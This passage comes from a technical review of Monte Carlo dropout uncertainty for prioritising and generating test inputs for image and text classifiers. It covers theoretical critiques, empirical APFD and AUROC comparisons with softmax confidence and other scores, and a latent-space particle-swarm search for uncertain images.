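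Byun and colleagues also tested a more direct measure of unfamiliarity, called surprise. It is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, divided by that example's distance to the nearest training example of another class. Both distances are between the outputs of the network's hidden units. Computing surprise requires the training data but no random masks.

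### Whether dropout uncertainty shrinks with more data

If dropout uncertainty measures a lack of knowledge, it should fall as the training set grows. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that it need not, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gave a short proof. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example a thousand times leaves the average unchanged, so training finds the same weights and the random dropout masks produce the same spread of predictions. An exact Bayesian posterior would become much narrower, because each copy would count as new evidence.

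Disagreement between dropout runs does not always shrink as a model sees more data. Suppose the data follow y = 2x exactly, and a model with a single weight w uses dropout that removes the input half the time and doubles it otherwise. Each run predicts either 2wx or 0. Training minimises the average of $(2x - 2wx)^2$ and $(2x)^2$, which gives w = 1. At x = 1, half the runs predict 2 and half predict 0, whether the model has seen ten examples or a million.

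One objection to the proof is that it keeps the penalty on the weights fixed. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out that the Bayesian derivation requires a weaker penalty for a larger dataset. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the model with one weight, which has no penalty.

Adjusting the dropout rate is a better answer. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes the problem to the fixed rate, and *Concrete Dropout*, by Gal and colleagues, proposes a variant that learns the rate from the data. In the example, the loss is lowest at a rate of zero, where all runs agree on the right answer. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that there is still no guarantee of how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference. Most networks that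 a tester receives, however, have a fixed rate.

The spread does respond to training in some large networks. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) trained classifiers on ten portions of a set of 137,593 chest and other radiographs, and measured the standard deviation across 30 dropout runs on 34,860 separate images. The average spread fell during training until about when the loss on those images was lowest, then rose as the networks overfitted. Because the spread was averaged over all the images, this doesn't establish that it was larger on the unfamiliar ones.

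For a ranking, the overall level of uncertainty matters less than its pattern, meaning whether the scores are higher in regions without training data.

### Uncertainty in gaps between the data

Foong and colleagues proved that the pattern can be wrong. They considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs $\max(0, a_i(x))$, where $a_i$ is a linear function of the input. If dropout applies to the hidden units, the variance of the network's output across masks is

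$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\, \max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

where $w_i$ are the output weights and $b$ is a constant that the network adds. Each squared term is zero on one side of a line and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex, and so is the sum. On the straight line between any two inputs, the variance can therefore never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the network is certain about two clusters of training data, it must also be certain about everything directly between them.

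On data with two separate clusters, two reference methods that come close to exact Bayesian inference were much less certain between the clusters than near them. Dropout was about equally certain in both places, so its approximation had caused the overconfidence, not the network or the prior.

In principle, deeper networks can avoid this. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, dropout can produce almost any pattern of uncertainty, but the proof fails if dropout also applies to the inputs, as the original Bayesian derivation requires. Training also may not find a good pattern even when one exists. In their experiments, the standard deviation between clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they set a network's weights to match the reference and then resumed ordinary training, the extra uncertainty between the clusters disappeared.

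They then used uncertainty to choose training examples from 11,934 records of a ship's propulsion system. Each method started with five records and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the record with the highest uncertainty. For a network with one hidden layer, choosing by dropout's uncertainty gave a final error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random choice. With nearly exact inference, choosing by uncertainty gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice. Dropout's uncertainty clearly beat random choice only with three hidden layers, and then by about 10%.

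Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar pattern in networks with two hidden layers. They fitted models to noisy samples from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the training data. A Gaussian process (a method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions) and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout uncertainty stayed almost constant. In a two-dimensional version, they left a region of rapid oscillations out of the training data. The dropout network made large errors there, but its uncertainty was no higher than elsewhere, so ranking inputs by variance would not have led a tester to that region.

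Pooling the dropout runs of networks with different random starting weights brought the pattern closer to that of the Bayesian methods. The networks differed most where data were scarce. A single dropout network misses these differences because its masks stay close to one peak of the posterior. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

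All these experiments used small regression problems. In a classifier, the probabilities have to pass through a tie between a cluster of 8s and a cluster of 9s, which helpfully raises predictive entropy even if the raw scores have little variance. The missing uncertainty is more of a problem between two groups of the same class, such as two styles of writing a 7. The network can give that class a high probability all the way between them, so the uncertainty score can stay low even for inputs unlike any in the training data.

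The validity of the Bayesian interpretation of dropout is also disputed. *Variational Bayesian Dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) showed that its variational objective is not well defined. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, whereas the true posterior spreads over a continuous range, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. The original derivation avoids this by using narrow Gaussians. The uncertainty scores can still be useful despite this flaw, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

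### Whether mutual information isolates a lack of knowledge

Recent work has questioned whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, even when inference is exact. Young's counterexample uses two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin toss. All the training data are at input 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At input 1, the label equals the result of the toss. Exact Bayesian inference gives input 1 a mutual information of 0.693, the maximum for two classes. More data at input 0 never reduces it, but a single label at input 1 removes it. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, therefore conflicts with the usual definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove.

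This contradiction does little harm to testers, because exact mutual information is high for the inputs they want to find, those like input 1 that the training data don't cover. But testers have only an approximation. Young also trained groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem, in which the correct mutual information is 0.368. The networks' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. When the hidden coin is unknown, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is (0.5, 0.5), and all the networks converged on it. Estimated mutual information therefore fell almost to zero, even though the coin was still unknown. Predictive entropy would still have been high.

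Young's second result is that, in linear models with more weights than training examples, the variance between separately trained models depends on the size of their random starting weights, which the programmer chooses. Young takes this as evidence that disagreement reflects the training procedure. This is less of a problem for ranking, because the variance is also proportional to the squared length of the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can produce. The exact Bayesian variance is proportional to the same quantity, so both rank inputs in the same order. These results are about ensembles, and Young did not test dropout.

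*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and can be a very poor one. The estimate is calculated from the model's current probabilities, so if they are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. The paper suggests that mutual information often works better as a measure of how much the next label would reveal about the model's weights, which helps explain why it can be useful in active learning.

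In practice, the two components also tend to be correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In the paper's own experiments, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network but 0.312 for one trained from scratch. At 0.985, ranking inputs by mutual information gives nearly the same list as ranking them by the noise estimate, so a tester can't use mutual information to tell smudged digits from unfamiliar ones.

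### From uncertainty to the probability of error

If an input has only one correct label, disagreement between runs means that some runs are wrong. When 60 of 100 runs predict 4 and 40 predict 9, at least 40 are wrong. The variation ratio is therefore the smallest possible share of wrong runs. But the prediction under test may be 4, and 4 may be correct. If the ratio is zero, the runs are either all right or all wrong.

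The chance that a prediction is wrong depends on the true class probabilities. Let $\pi_c(x)$ be the probability that the correct label of input $x$ is $c$. If the classifier predicts $\hat y$, then

$$P(\text{error} \mid x) = 1 - \pi_{\hat y}(x)$$

If the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, the chance of error is exactly 1 minus its top probability. How the rest is divided among the other classes makes no difference. It does affect entropy and the *DeepGini* score, which can therefore rank inputs in the wrong order:

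| Class probabilities | Chance of error | Entropy | *DeepGini* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, and 0.05 for each of eight other classes | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.62 |

Both scores rank the second input above the first, although the first is more likely to be misclassified. This can happen only with three or more classes, because with two, a lower top probability always means higher entropy.

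*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a general rule for choosing a score, which is to compute the smallest expected loss under the model's probabilities. For squared error, this score is the variance. For log loss, which is higher when the model gave the true label less probability, it is entropy. For a tester who counts errors, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the score is 1 minus the top probability.

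*Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) proves that a score reaches the highest possible AUROC only if it ranks inputs by their true chance of error. The proof is for two classes, but the argument extends to more because a prediction is still either right or wrong. If a classifier's ordinary probabilities were the true ones, no dropout score could rank errors better than softmax confidence.

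Calibration usually means only that, for example, about 90% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The error rate can still vary widely among those predictions. Suppose 1,000 inputs have a confidence of 0.9 and 100 of them are misclassified. If the dropout runs disagree on 200 of the inputs, and those include 80 of the errors, the error rate is 40% where the runs disagree and 2.5% where they agree. Dropout would then add a lot of information, even though the classifier is calibrated. The theory doesn't determine whether real errors are distributed this way.

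Calibration can also fail on new kinds of input. Pignet and colleagues limit their results to test data from the same source as the training data. A search that generates images and keeps the most uncertain ones moves away from that source, so its images can have a very different error rate from ordinary images with the same confidence.

### Errors on which all runs agree

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that methods based on the spread of predictions necessarily miss part of what a model doesn't know. For a network that predicts a number, the expected squared error at an input has three parts:

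$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the noise, $f(x)$ the true value without noise and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction of all the networks that training could have produced. The middle term is the squared bias, an error that the networks share. If the true value is 10 and five networks predict 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, their variance is 0.004 and the squared bias is 25. Comparing the networks with each other reveals only the variance.

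Jiménez and colleagues showed that networks in an ensemble can agree on wrong predictions. They used ten networks, each of which predicted both a value and its noise. The true curve had steep oscillations and very little noise on the left, and was smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which is used to prevent overfitting, stopped all ten networks from following the oscillations. The networks therefore agreed on the left even though they were wrong, and their noise estimates there were too high because they included this error. Dropout is a form of regularisation and can cause the same bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

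*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that the spread can be trusted locally if the model is epistemically calibrated, because any bias then shows up in the spread. However, the paper defines bias as an average over inputs that receive the same prediction, whereas Jiménez and colleagues define it at each input. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a model can be epistemically calibrated and still be wrong about the image a tester is looking at.

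Some uncertainty scores can reveal errors caused by bias. If a classifier has failed to learn a distinction and all its runs return (0.5, 0.5), the high predictive entropy reveals the problem. But no dropout score can reveal an error when every run is confident in the same wrong class. For example, suppose all the trucks in the training photographs are on roads and all the boats are on water. Every dropout mask may then confidently give "boat" for a truck on a ferry, because the background was enough to classify every training example. Entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio are all close to zero for that picture, so it ranks near the bottom and a search for high uncertainty misses it. More runs only make the near-zero estimates more precise.

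## How well uncertainty ranks errors in existing test sets

Labelled test sets make it easy to check whether uncertainty points to errors. Researchers rank the inputs by uncertainty without using the labels, then use the labels to see how near the top of the list the errors are. The validity of these inputs is less in doubt than that of generated images, because people have already labelled them. In studies since 2019, dropout scores have ranked errors far better than chance, but on ordinary test data they have generally done no better than softmax scores from a single run.

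### Digit classifiers and runway images

In 2019, Byun and colleagues trained four digit classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on EMNIST, a later extension of it. They ranked the test images by three scores: the entropy of one ordinary softmax output, the predictive entropy from dropout, and distance-based surprise computed from the network's last layer.

| Network | Accuracy on EMNIST | Random order | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 10 runs | Dropout, 100 runs | Surprise |
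|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 0.51 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| B | 89.7% | 0.53 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| C | 86.1% | 0.54 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| D | 72.9% | 0.58 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.881 |

The scores in the table are ratios to the area for a perfect ordering. In their abstract, Byun and colleagues describe them as the percentage of inputs correctly flagged, but a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the flagged images were errors. A random ordering doesn't score 0.5 on this scale either. With an error rate of $f$, it scores

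$$\frac{1/2}{1 - f/2} = \frac{1}{2 - f}$$

which is 0.58 for network D. Its score of 0.88 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

When the results are converted to AUROC, softmax entropy, which takes one run per image, scores 0.947 on network A, and dropout with 100 runs per image scores 0.934. The two scores are within about 0.001 of each other on each of the other three networks, so the extra runs did not improve the ranking.

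Both scores ranked errors worse on the less accurate networks, with AUROC falling from about 0.94 on network A to 0.86 on network D. All four networks were at least 97.7% accurate on validation images, so network D's large drop in accuracy suggests that it generalized poorly from MNIST to EMNIST. Byun and colleagues suggest that this may explain the weaker ranking. If they are right, uncertainty ranks errors less well for the networks that make the most mistakes on new data, although four networks are too few to establish a rule.

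They also tested two runway networks, which estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, on images from a flight simulator. An estimate counted as an error if it was off by more than 0.25 on average, with outputs scaled from −1 to 1. Ranking by dropout variance scored 0.828 and 0.749 on the two networks with 10 runs, and 0.862 and 0.776 with 100 runs. A random ordering would score 0.51 and 0.52. The extra runs helped much more here than on the digits, where they added at most 0.005.

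The runway networks have no softmax output, and the distance-based surprise measure needs classes, so Byun and colleagues could not compare dropout with a score that takes less computation. Dropout did beat chance on this task, where a single run gives no uncertainty estimate. Some of the images with high uncertainty were taken near an intersection, where no centre line was visible. More training might not help much with such images, because the information is missing from the picture.

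### Correlation with misclassification

In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly different scores correlate with misclassification across eight combinations of network and dataset. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. For the dropout scores, they ran each image through the network 50 times. They then computed the variance of the class probabilities and a second score that compares the runs' votes with an even split over all classes.

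Averaged over the eight cases, the correlation was 0.24 for dropout variance, 0.29 for softmax confidence and 0.33 for the vote score. Ma and colleagues call correlations of this size moderate, which understates how good the rankings are, because the coefficient they used can't get close to 1 when errors are rare.

The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of inputs and checks whether the one with the higher score also has the worse outcome. Most pairs consist of two correct predictions, which have the same outcome and therefore no order to match. If no two inputs have the same score, the coefficient depends only on AUROC and the error rate:

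$$\tau = (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{2f(1-f)}$$

At an error rate of 8%, a perfect ranking has a correlation of only 0.38. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks with this error rate, dropout variance had a correlation of 0.28, which corresponds to a good AUROC of 0.87. Across the eight cases, the calculated AUROC of dropout variance ranges from 0.83 to 0.99.

Ma and colleagues added dropout layers with a rate of 0.25 to this CIFAR-10 network after training it. The Bayesian derivation doesn't cover networks trained without dropout, but the scores still ranked this network's errors well.

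Ties raise the coefficient, which casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' comparison between scores. Both the vote score and softmax confidence produce many ties, because fifty votes can give only a limited number of scores and a computer may round many high confidences to exactly 1. For one MNIST network with an error rate of 1.5%, the same formula gives a maximum of 0.17 without ties, but Ma and colleagues report 0.28 for softmax confidence and 0.36 for the vote score. These two scores did best overall, and ties may account for part of their lead.

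### Surprise measures

Surprise can be measured by likelihood as well as by distance. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training examples surround the new input. Testers who expect errors on unfamiliar inputs could use either version instead of dropout.

In a preprint from April 2019, Ma and colleagues found almost no correlation between surprise and misclassification, with no coefficient above 0.08 on ordinary test images. In the revised version from November, the correlation averaged 0.24 for distance-based surprise, the same as for dropout variance, and 0.13 for likelihood-based surprise. They had written their own code for both surprise measures in the preprint, but used publicly available code for the revision. A fault in the first implementation could explain the near-zero results, although they also changed some of the networks. In the revised abstract, they write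 that uncertainty is three times stronger than surprise, which isn't true of the distance-based version.

Later studies also found that distance-based surprise ranks errors fairly well, but the results depend on how the inputs are ordered. Its inventors wanted to cover a wide range of surprise values, so some researchers divide the range into bins and start with one input from each, which puts a mixture of surprising and unsurprising inputs at the top of the list. On MNIST, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* reports an APFD of roughly 0.65 for this method and 0.92 for putting the most surprising inputs first.

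### A comparison over 100 trained networks

Training the same network twice can give different results, so a small difference between two scores may be due to chance. In *Simple Techniques* (2022), Weiss and Tonella repeated the *DeepGini* experiments with 100 trained networks for each dataset. They compared 39 ways of ranking inputs, including the variation ratio over 200 runs with dropout.

They used each test set on its own and then again with corrupted inputs added. The corruptions imitate problems that occur in practice, such as blurred or noisy images. For IMDb film reviews, which the network classifies as positive or negative, the corruptions are typing errors and wrong autocorrections. The AUROC values below come from converting the reported APFD values using the networks' error rates.

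| Test set | Error rate | Softmax confidence: APFD | AUROC | Dropout: APFD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9% | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| MNIST with corrupted images | 6.3% | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.933 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.9% | 0.864 | 0.904 | 0.837 | 0.874 |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 27.8% | 0.723 | 0.808 | 0.731 | 0.820 |
| Film reviews | 16.3% | 0.735 | 0.781 | 0.604 | 0.624 |
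| Film reviews with corrupted text | 19.7% | 0.689 | 0.736 | 0.566 | 0.582 |

Dropout ranked errors less well than softmax confidence on all three ordinary test sets. Even the seemingly small difference on MNIST matters to someone paying for labels. The model misclassifies about 85 of the 10,000 test images, and the average error has about 135 correct predictions ahead of it in the softmax ranking, compared with about 220 in the dropout ranking.

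Dropout did better once the corrupted images were added, with an AUROC advantage of 0.026 on MNIST and 0.012 on Fashion-MNIST. This fits the idea that dropout responds to unfamiliar inputs, which softmax confidence can miss. Weiss and Tonella also retrained the networks on the highest-ranked inputs. With corrupted images, the inputs picked by dropout improved accuracy the most, by 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points more than random picks. For inputs picked by softmax confidence, the gains were 0.9 and 1.4 points, but the differences between uncertainty scores in this experiment were not statistically significant.

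Ties could explain the poor result on film reviews. If all 200 runs vote for the same class, the variation ratio is zero. All inputs with a ratio of zero tie in the ranking, so any errors among those inputs are placed in random order. Softmax confidence still ranks a review at 0.80 as more uncertain than one at 0.99. With only two classes, all scores from a single run give the same order, and all four that Weiss and Tonella tested had an APFD of 0.735.

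*FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied the *DeepGini* formula, which avoids most ties, to class probabilities averaged over 50 dropout runs. On ordinary test sets, this gave a mean APFD of 0.823 over eight image classifiers, compared with 0.830 for the same formula on a single run. Averaging over dropout runs gave a lower APFD on seven of the eight classifiers.

On corrupted images, dropout was better on six of the eight classifiers, but never by more than 0.005, and both methods averaged 0.712. As in the replication, dropout does slightly worse on ordinary images and slightly better on most corrupted ones. The gains are very small for the extra time dropout takes. Chen and colleagues needed 19 minutes on average to rank 10,000 images with dropout, and less than five seconds with a single run.

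### Whether dropout adds information to softmax confidence

Among inputs with the same softmax confidence, those with higher dropout scores may be misclassified more often. If so, dropout could be useful alongside confidence even if it is no better alone. The comparisons above don't test this because they rank inputs by one score at a time.

Ma and colleagues came closest to such a test when they tried a combined score, dropout variance divided by softmax confidence. An input scores high if the dropout runs vary a lot and the ordinary prediction has low confidence. In all eight cases, the combined score had a higher correlation with misclassification than variance alone, but a lower one than softmax confidence alone. Ties may have inflated the softmax figures, so this doesn't prove that dropout adds nothing, but it gives a tester no reason to do the extra runs.

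The choice of formula also affects how much new information dropout could provide. Predictive entropy and Chen and colleagues' score both use averaged probabilities, which will often be close to those from an ordinary run, so it is unsurprising that they rank errors about as well as softmax scores. Variance and the variation ratio depend more on differences between runs, which softmax confidence can't measure, but they did worse on ordinary test data in these studies. Mutual information isolates these differences more cleanly, but none of the rankings above used it.

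### Errors made with high confidence

Errors made with high confidence end up near the bottom of any uncertainty ranking, and their number depends on the data. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, studied this for a system in operation, using uncertainty to reject predictions, for example so that a person could classify the image instead. They set the threshold on separate data so that it would reject about 10% of correct predictions.

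On ordinary MNIST images, the network was 97% accurate. With a threshold on its softmax scores, it accepted about 88% of the images and was almost always right on them. Nearly all the errors were therefore among the 12% with the highest uncertainty, where a tester would have found them early. On corrupted images, accuracy was 76% without rejection, and most of the methods raised it above 95% on the images they accepted. Up to one in 20 accepted predictions could still be wrong, and a tester who labels only uncertain images would miss those errors.

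Chen and colleagues designed *FAST* to bring confident errors forward. They noticed that some features in a network's late layers contribute very little to confident correct predictions but a lot to confident errors. *FAST* switches these features off:

1. For each class, collect training images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.
2. Switch off one feature at a time and measure how much the average confidence falls.
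3. Mark the features with the smallest effect as unnecessary for that class.
4. For a new image, find the predicted class in an ordinary run.
5. Switch off the features marked for that class, run the remaining layers again and compute the uncertainty from the new output.

*FAST* resembles dropout, but it uses one chosen mask for each class instead of many random ones. If a confident prediction relied on the masked features, its confidence falls and the image moves up the ranking. The method needs some training data and access to the network's internals.

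Across the eight classifiers, *FAST* had a mean APFD of 0.854 on ordinary images and 0.736 on corrupted ones, compared with 0.830 and 0.712 for a single run. *FAST* took about two minutes to process 10,000 images, far less than dropout. Chen and colleagues suggest that dropout did worse because random masks sometimes remove features that the network needs.

The advantage did not appear in a later comparison. Li and colleagues tested *FAST* on six datasets in 2026, and its APFD on the ordinary test data was lower than that of *DeepGini* on all six. The largest difference was on ImageNet-100, where *FAST* scored 0.806 and *DeepGini* 0.869. On corrupted data, *FAST* was better on three of the six, by less than 0.006 each time. Jialuo Chen, first author on the *FAST* paper, also co-wrote this comparison, so it is unlikely that the method was misunderstood. The two studies used different networks,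 and the best features to switch off may depend on the network.

### Corrupted and adversarial test sets in 2026

Li and colleagues' experiments are the broadest of these comparisons. They cover four image datasets and two text datasets, AG News (news articles in four categories) and DBpedia (Wikipedia descriptions in 14 categories). Each dataset comes in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. The adversarial versions are half ordinary inputs and half inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the network fail, often so slightly that people don't notice.

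They compared 23 existing methods with their own. The table shows the results for softmax confidence, which are typical of the scores from a single run. Those scores differ from each other by less than 0.02.

| Dataset | Error rate, ordinary | APFD, ordinary | AUROC, ordinary | APFD, corrupted | APFD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.5% | 0.837 | 0.864 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
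| CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 0.771 | 0.838 | 0.700 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | 4.6% | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.878 | 0.503 |
| ImageNet-100 | 11.2% | 0.869 | 0.915 | 0.861 | 0.844 |
| AG News | 6.6% | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| DBpedia | 1.0% | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.807 | 0.827 |

On ordinary data, softmax confidence has an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.92, so it remains a strong baseline. It takes less than a tenth of a second to compute once the network has run.

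The other columns are harder to judge because the conversion to AUROC requires error rates, which Li and colleagues don't give for the corrupted and adversarial sets.

On corrupted Fashion-MNIST, the best method had an APFD of 0.589. No ordering can exceed $1 - f/2$, where $f$ is the error rate, so the error rate can't be above 82%, and the AUROC of softmax confidence can't be above 0.77. The AUROC is probably lower, because Li and colleagues took these images from the set that Weiss and Tonella had created for the *Simple Techniques* replication, where the networks got about 46% of the corrupted images wrong. At that error rate, softmax confidence's APFD of 0.548 means an AUROC of about 0.59. The ranking is then only a little better than chance, although the high error rate makes its APFD look even worse.

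Softmax confidence ranked errors almost randomly on the adversarial sets for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with APFDs between 0.496 and 0.516. The error rate hardly affects this result, because an APFD of 0.5 always means an AUROC of 0.5. Since softmax confidence ranked ordinary errors well, the altered images that fooled the networks must have received, on average, about as much confidence as the correct predictions.

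The good result on adversarial ImageNet-100 is probably due to weaker attacks. The best APFD on this set was 0.851, which is possible only if at most 30% of the inputs were misclassified. Ordinary images make up half the set and account for about 6 of those 30 percentage points, so the network must have classified at least half of the altered images correctly.

Earlier experiments with adversarial images had given the opposite result. In the original *DeepGini* experiments, APFD on MNIST with adversarial images was above 0.98. Weiss and Tonella argued that such tests unfairly favour softmax scores. Many attacks make the smallest change that alters the prediction, so they leave the image close to a tie between two classes, where softmax confidence is low. An attack that continues past the tie can produce a confident error instead, and some of the five image attacks that Li and colleagues used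 can go far past it. The result of an adversarial test therefore depends heavily on the attack and its settings, and is weak evidence about errors on ordinary inputs.

Dropout doesn't reliably solve this problem. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images, made by altering images in repeated small steps, to the CIFAR-10 test set. On the network with an 8% error rate, the correlation between dropout variance and misclassification rose from 0.28 to 0.36. The maximum possible correlation also rose, from 0.38 to 0.70, because the network now misclassified more than half the images. The AUROC of dropout variance fell from 0.87 to about 0.75, although Ma and colleagues took such increases in correlation as a sign that the scores work better on adversarial data. Softmax confidence had a correlation of 0.71 on the same images, which is about the maximum.

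Li and colleagues used the method with bins, and the surprise measures did no better than chance in most of their experiments. On ordinary Fashion-MNIST, distance-based surprise had an APFD of 0.493 in their comparison, 0.767 in the replication, and about 0.8 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which started with the most surprising inputs. The low figures result from the ordering and don't show that unfamiliarity is useless for finding errors.

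Results from Li and colleagues' own method indicate that unfamiliarity does help. The method, which adds their ambiguity and unfamiliarity scores, had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and version, and the second highest in the other four. On ordinary data, its AUROC was 0.905 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.960 on DBpedia, compared with 0.864 and 0.911 for softmax confidence. On ImageNet-100, the difference was only 0.006.

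Li and colleagues chose the weights on a separate set of labelled examples and gave most of the weight to ambiguity. Unfamiliarity received 20%, or just 1% on ImageNet-100. Most errors in these test sets therefore seem to lie between classes, where a single softmax output already shows uncertainty. That would explain why dropout adds so little on ordinary data, where the unfamiliar inputs that might give it an advantage are rare.

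The combined score still left many errors undetected on corrupted and adversarial data. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST, its APFD was 0.559, hardly better than the 0.548 for softmax confidence. On adversarial SVHN, it reached 0.658, compared with 0.503.

Li and colleagues did not include dropout among the 23 methods, so their results don't show whether it would have ranked the corrupted inputs better. In the two studies that tested dropout on images, its largest gain in APFD over softmax confidence was 0.025, on MNIST. A gain of that size would still leave most of the errors in corrupted Fashion-MNIST scattered throughout the list.

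## A search that maximises dropout uncertainty in a generator's latent space

Unlike a ranking of existing images, a search can produce images more uncertain than any in the test set. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020), Byun and colleagues built a search that varies the codes of a generative model to raise the classifier's dropout uncertainty. Drawing codes at random found more valid errors in less time than this search did.

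### A generator that supplies the label

The generator is a modified variational autoencoder. In a standard one, the encoder maps each training image to a mean and a variance for every latent dimension, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from the normal distribution they define. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence between this distribution and the prior, a standard normal distribution. The KL term pulls the codes of all images together around zero. After training, a tester can discard the encoder, draw a code from the prior and decode it into a new image.

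An ordinary variational autoencoder produces images without labels, so Byun and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, in which the encoder and decoder also receive the class of each training image. To generate an image, the program picks a class, gives it to the decoder with a code, and records the class as the label.

The codes of real images don't match the prior exactly, so some random draws land where the decoder had little training. Dai and Wipf proposed the two-stage variational autoencoder to reduce this mismatch. A second autoencoder is trained on the codes of the first, and its own codes, $u$, follow the normal distribution more closely. Byun and colleagues nested two conditional autoencoders in this way. For digits and clothing, $u$ is a list of 32 numbers. The second autoencoder's decoder turns $u$ into a code for the first, whose decoder turns that code into an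 image. Both decoders also receive the chosen class.

### The algorithm and the particle swarm

The program collects 1,000 disagreements as follows:

1. Pick a class at random.
2. Choose a code $u$, either by drawing it from the normal distribution or by running a search.
3. Decode $u$ and the class into an image.
4. Run the classifier on the image and compare its prediction with the class.
5. If they differ, measure the distance from $u$ to every code already saved for that class. Save $u$ only if none of them is closer than a set threshold.
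6. Go back to step 1 until there are 1,000 saved cases.

The distance check prevents near-copies. Codes that pass it can still expose the same weakness, so 1,000 disagreements are not 1,000 separate faults.

The search in step 2 is particle swarm optimisation. It starts with a set of codes, called particles, at random positions, and each particle also has a velocity. In the usual form of the method, every particle moves at each step according to

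$$v \leftarrow \alpha v + \beta r_1 (p - u) + \gamma r_2 (g - u), \qquad u \leftarrow u + v$$

where $p$ is the best code this particle has visited, $g$ is the best code any particle has visited, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. The settings $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far a particle keeps its course, returns to its own best code and follows the swarm. With a large $\gamma$, the particles soon gather around one code. With a large $\beta$, they spend longer exploring different areas.

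A particle swarm needs only a score for each latent code, so it works even if the shape of the scoring function is unknown. However, it must compute a new dropout score for every particle after every move.

The algorithm compares the prediction with the label only for the code that the swarm returns. It may therefore miss disagreements at codes the swarm visited earlier, even though the classifier has already run on the images generated from them.

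### An objective with two terms

The swarm tries to raise a weighted sum of uncertainty and plausibility:

$$C(u) = w_1\,o_1(u) + w_2\,o_2(u), \qquad o_1(u) = \frac{e^{\sigma(u)} - 1}{e^{\sigma(u)} + 1}, \qquad o_2(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{\kappa} e^{-u_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma(u)$ is the predictive entropy of the dropout runs on the decoded image, and $\kappa$ is the number of latent dimensions.

The term $o_1$ maps the entropy to a value between 0 and 1. If the average output of the dropout runs is split evenly over $k$ classes, then $e^{\sigma} = k$ and $o_1 = (k-1)/(k+1)$, which is 0.33 for two classes, 0.5 for three and 0.82 for all ten. An image that the classifier finds equally likely to be any of the ten digits therefore scores more than twice as high as one that could be a 4 or a 9, and it is also less likely to be a digit.

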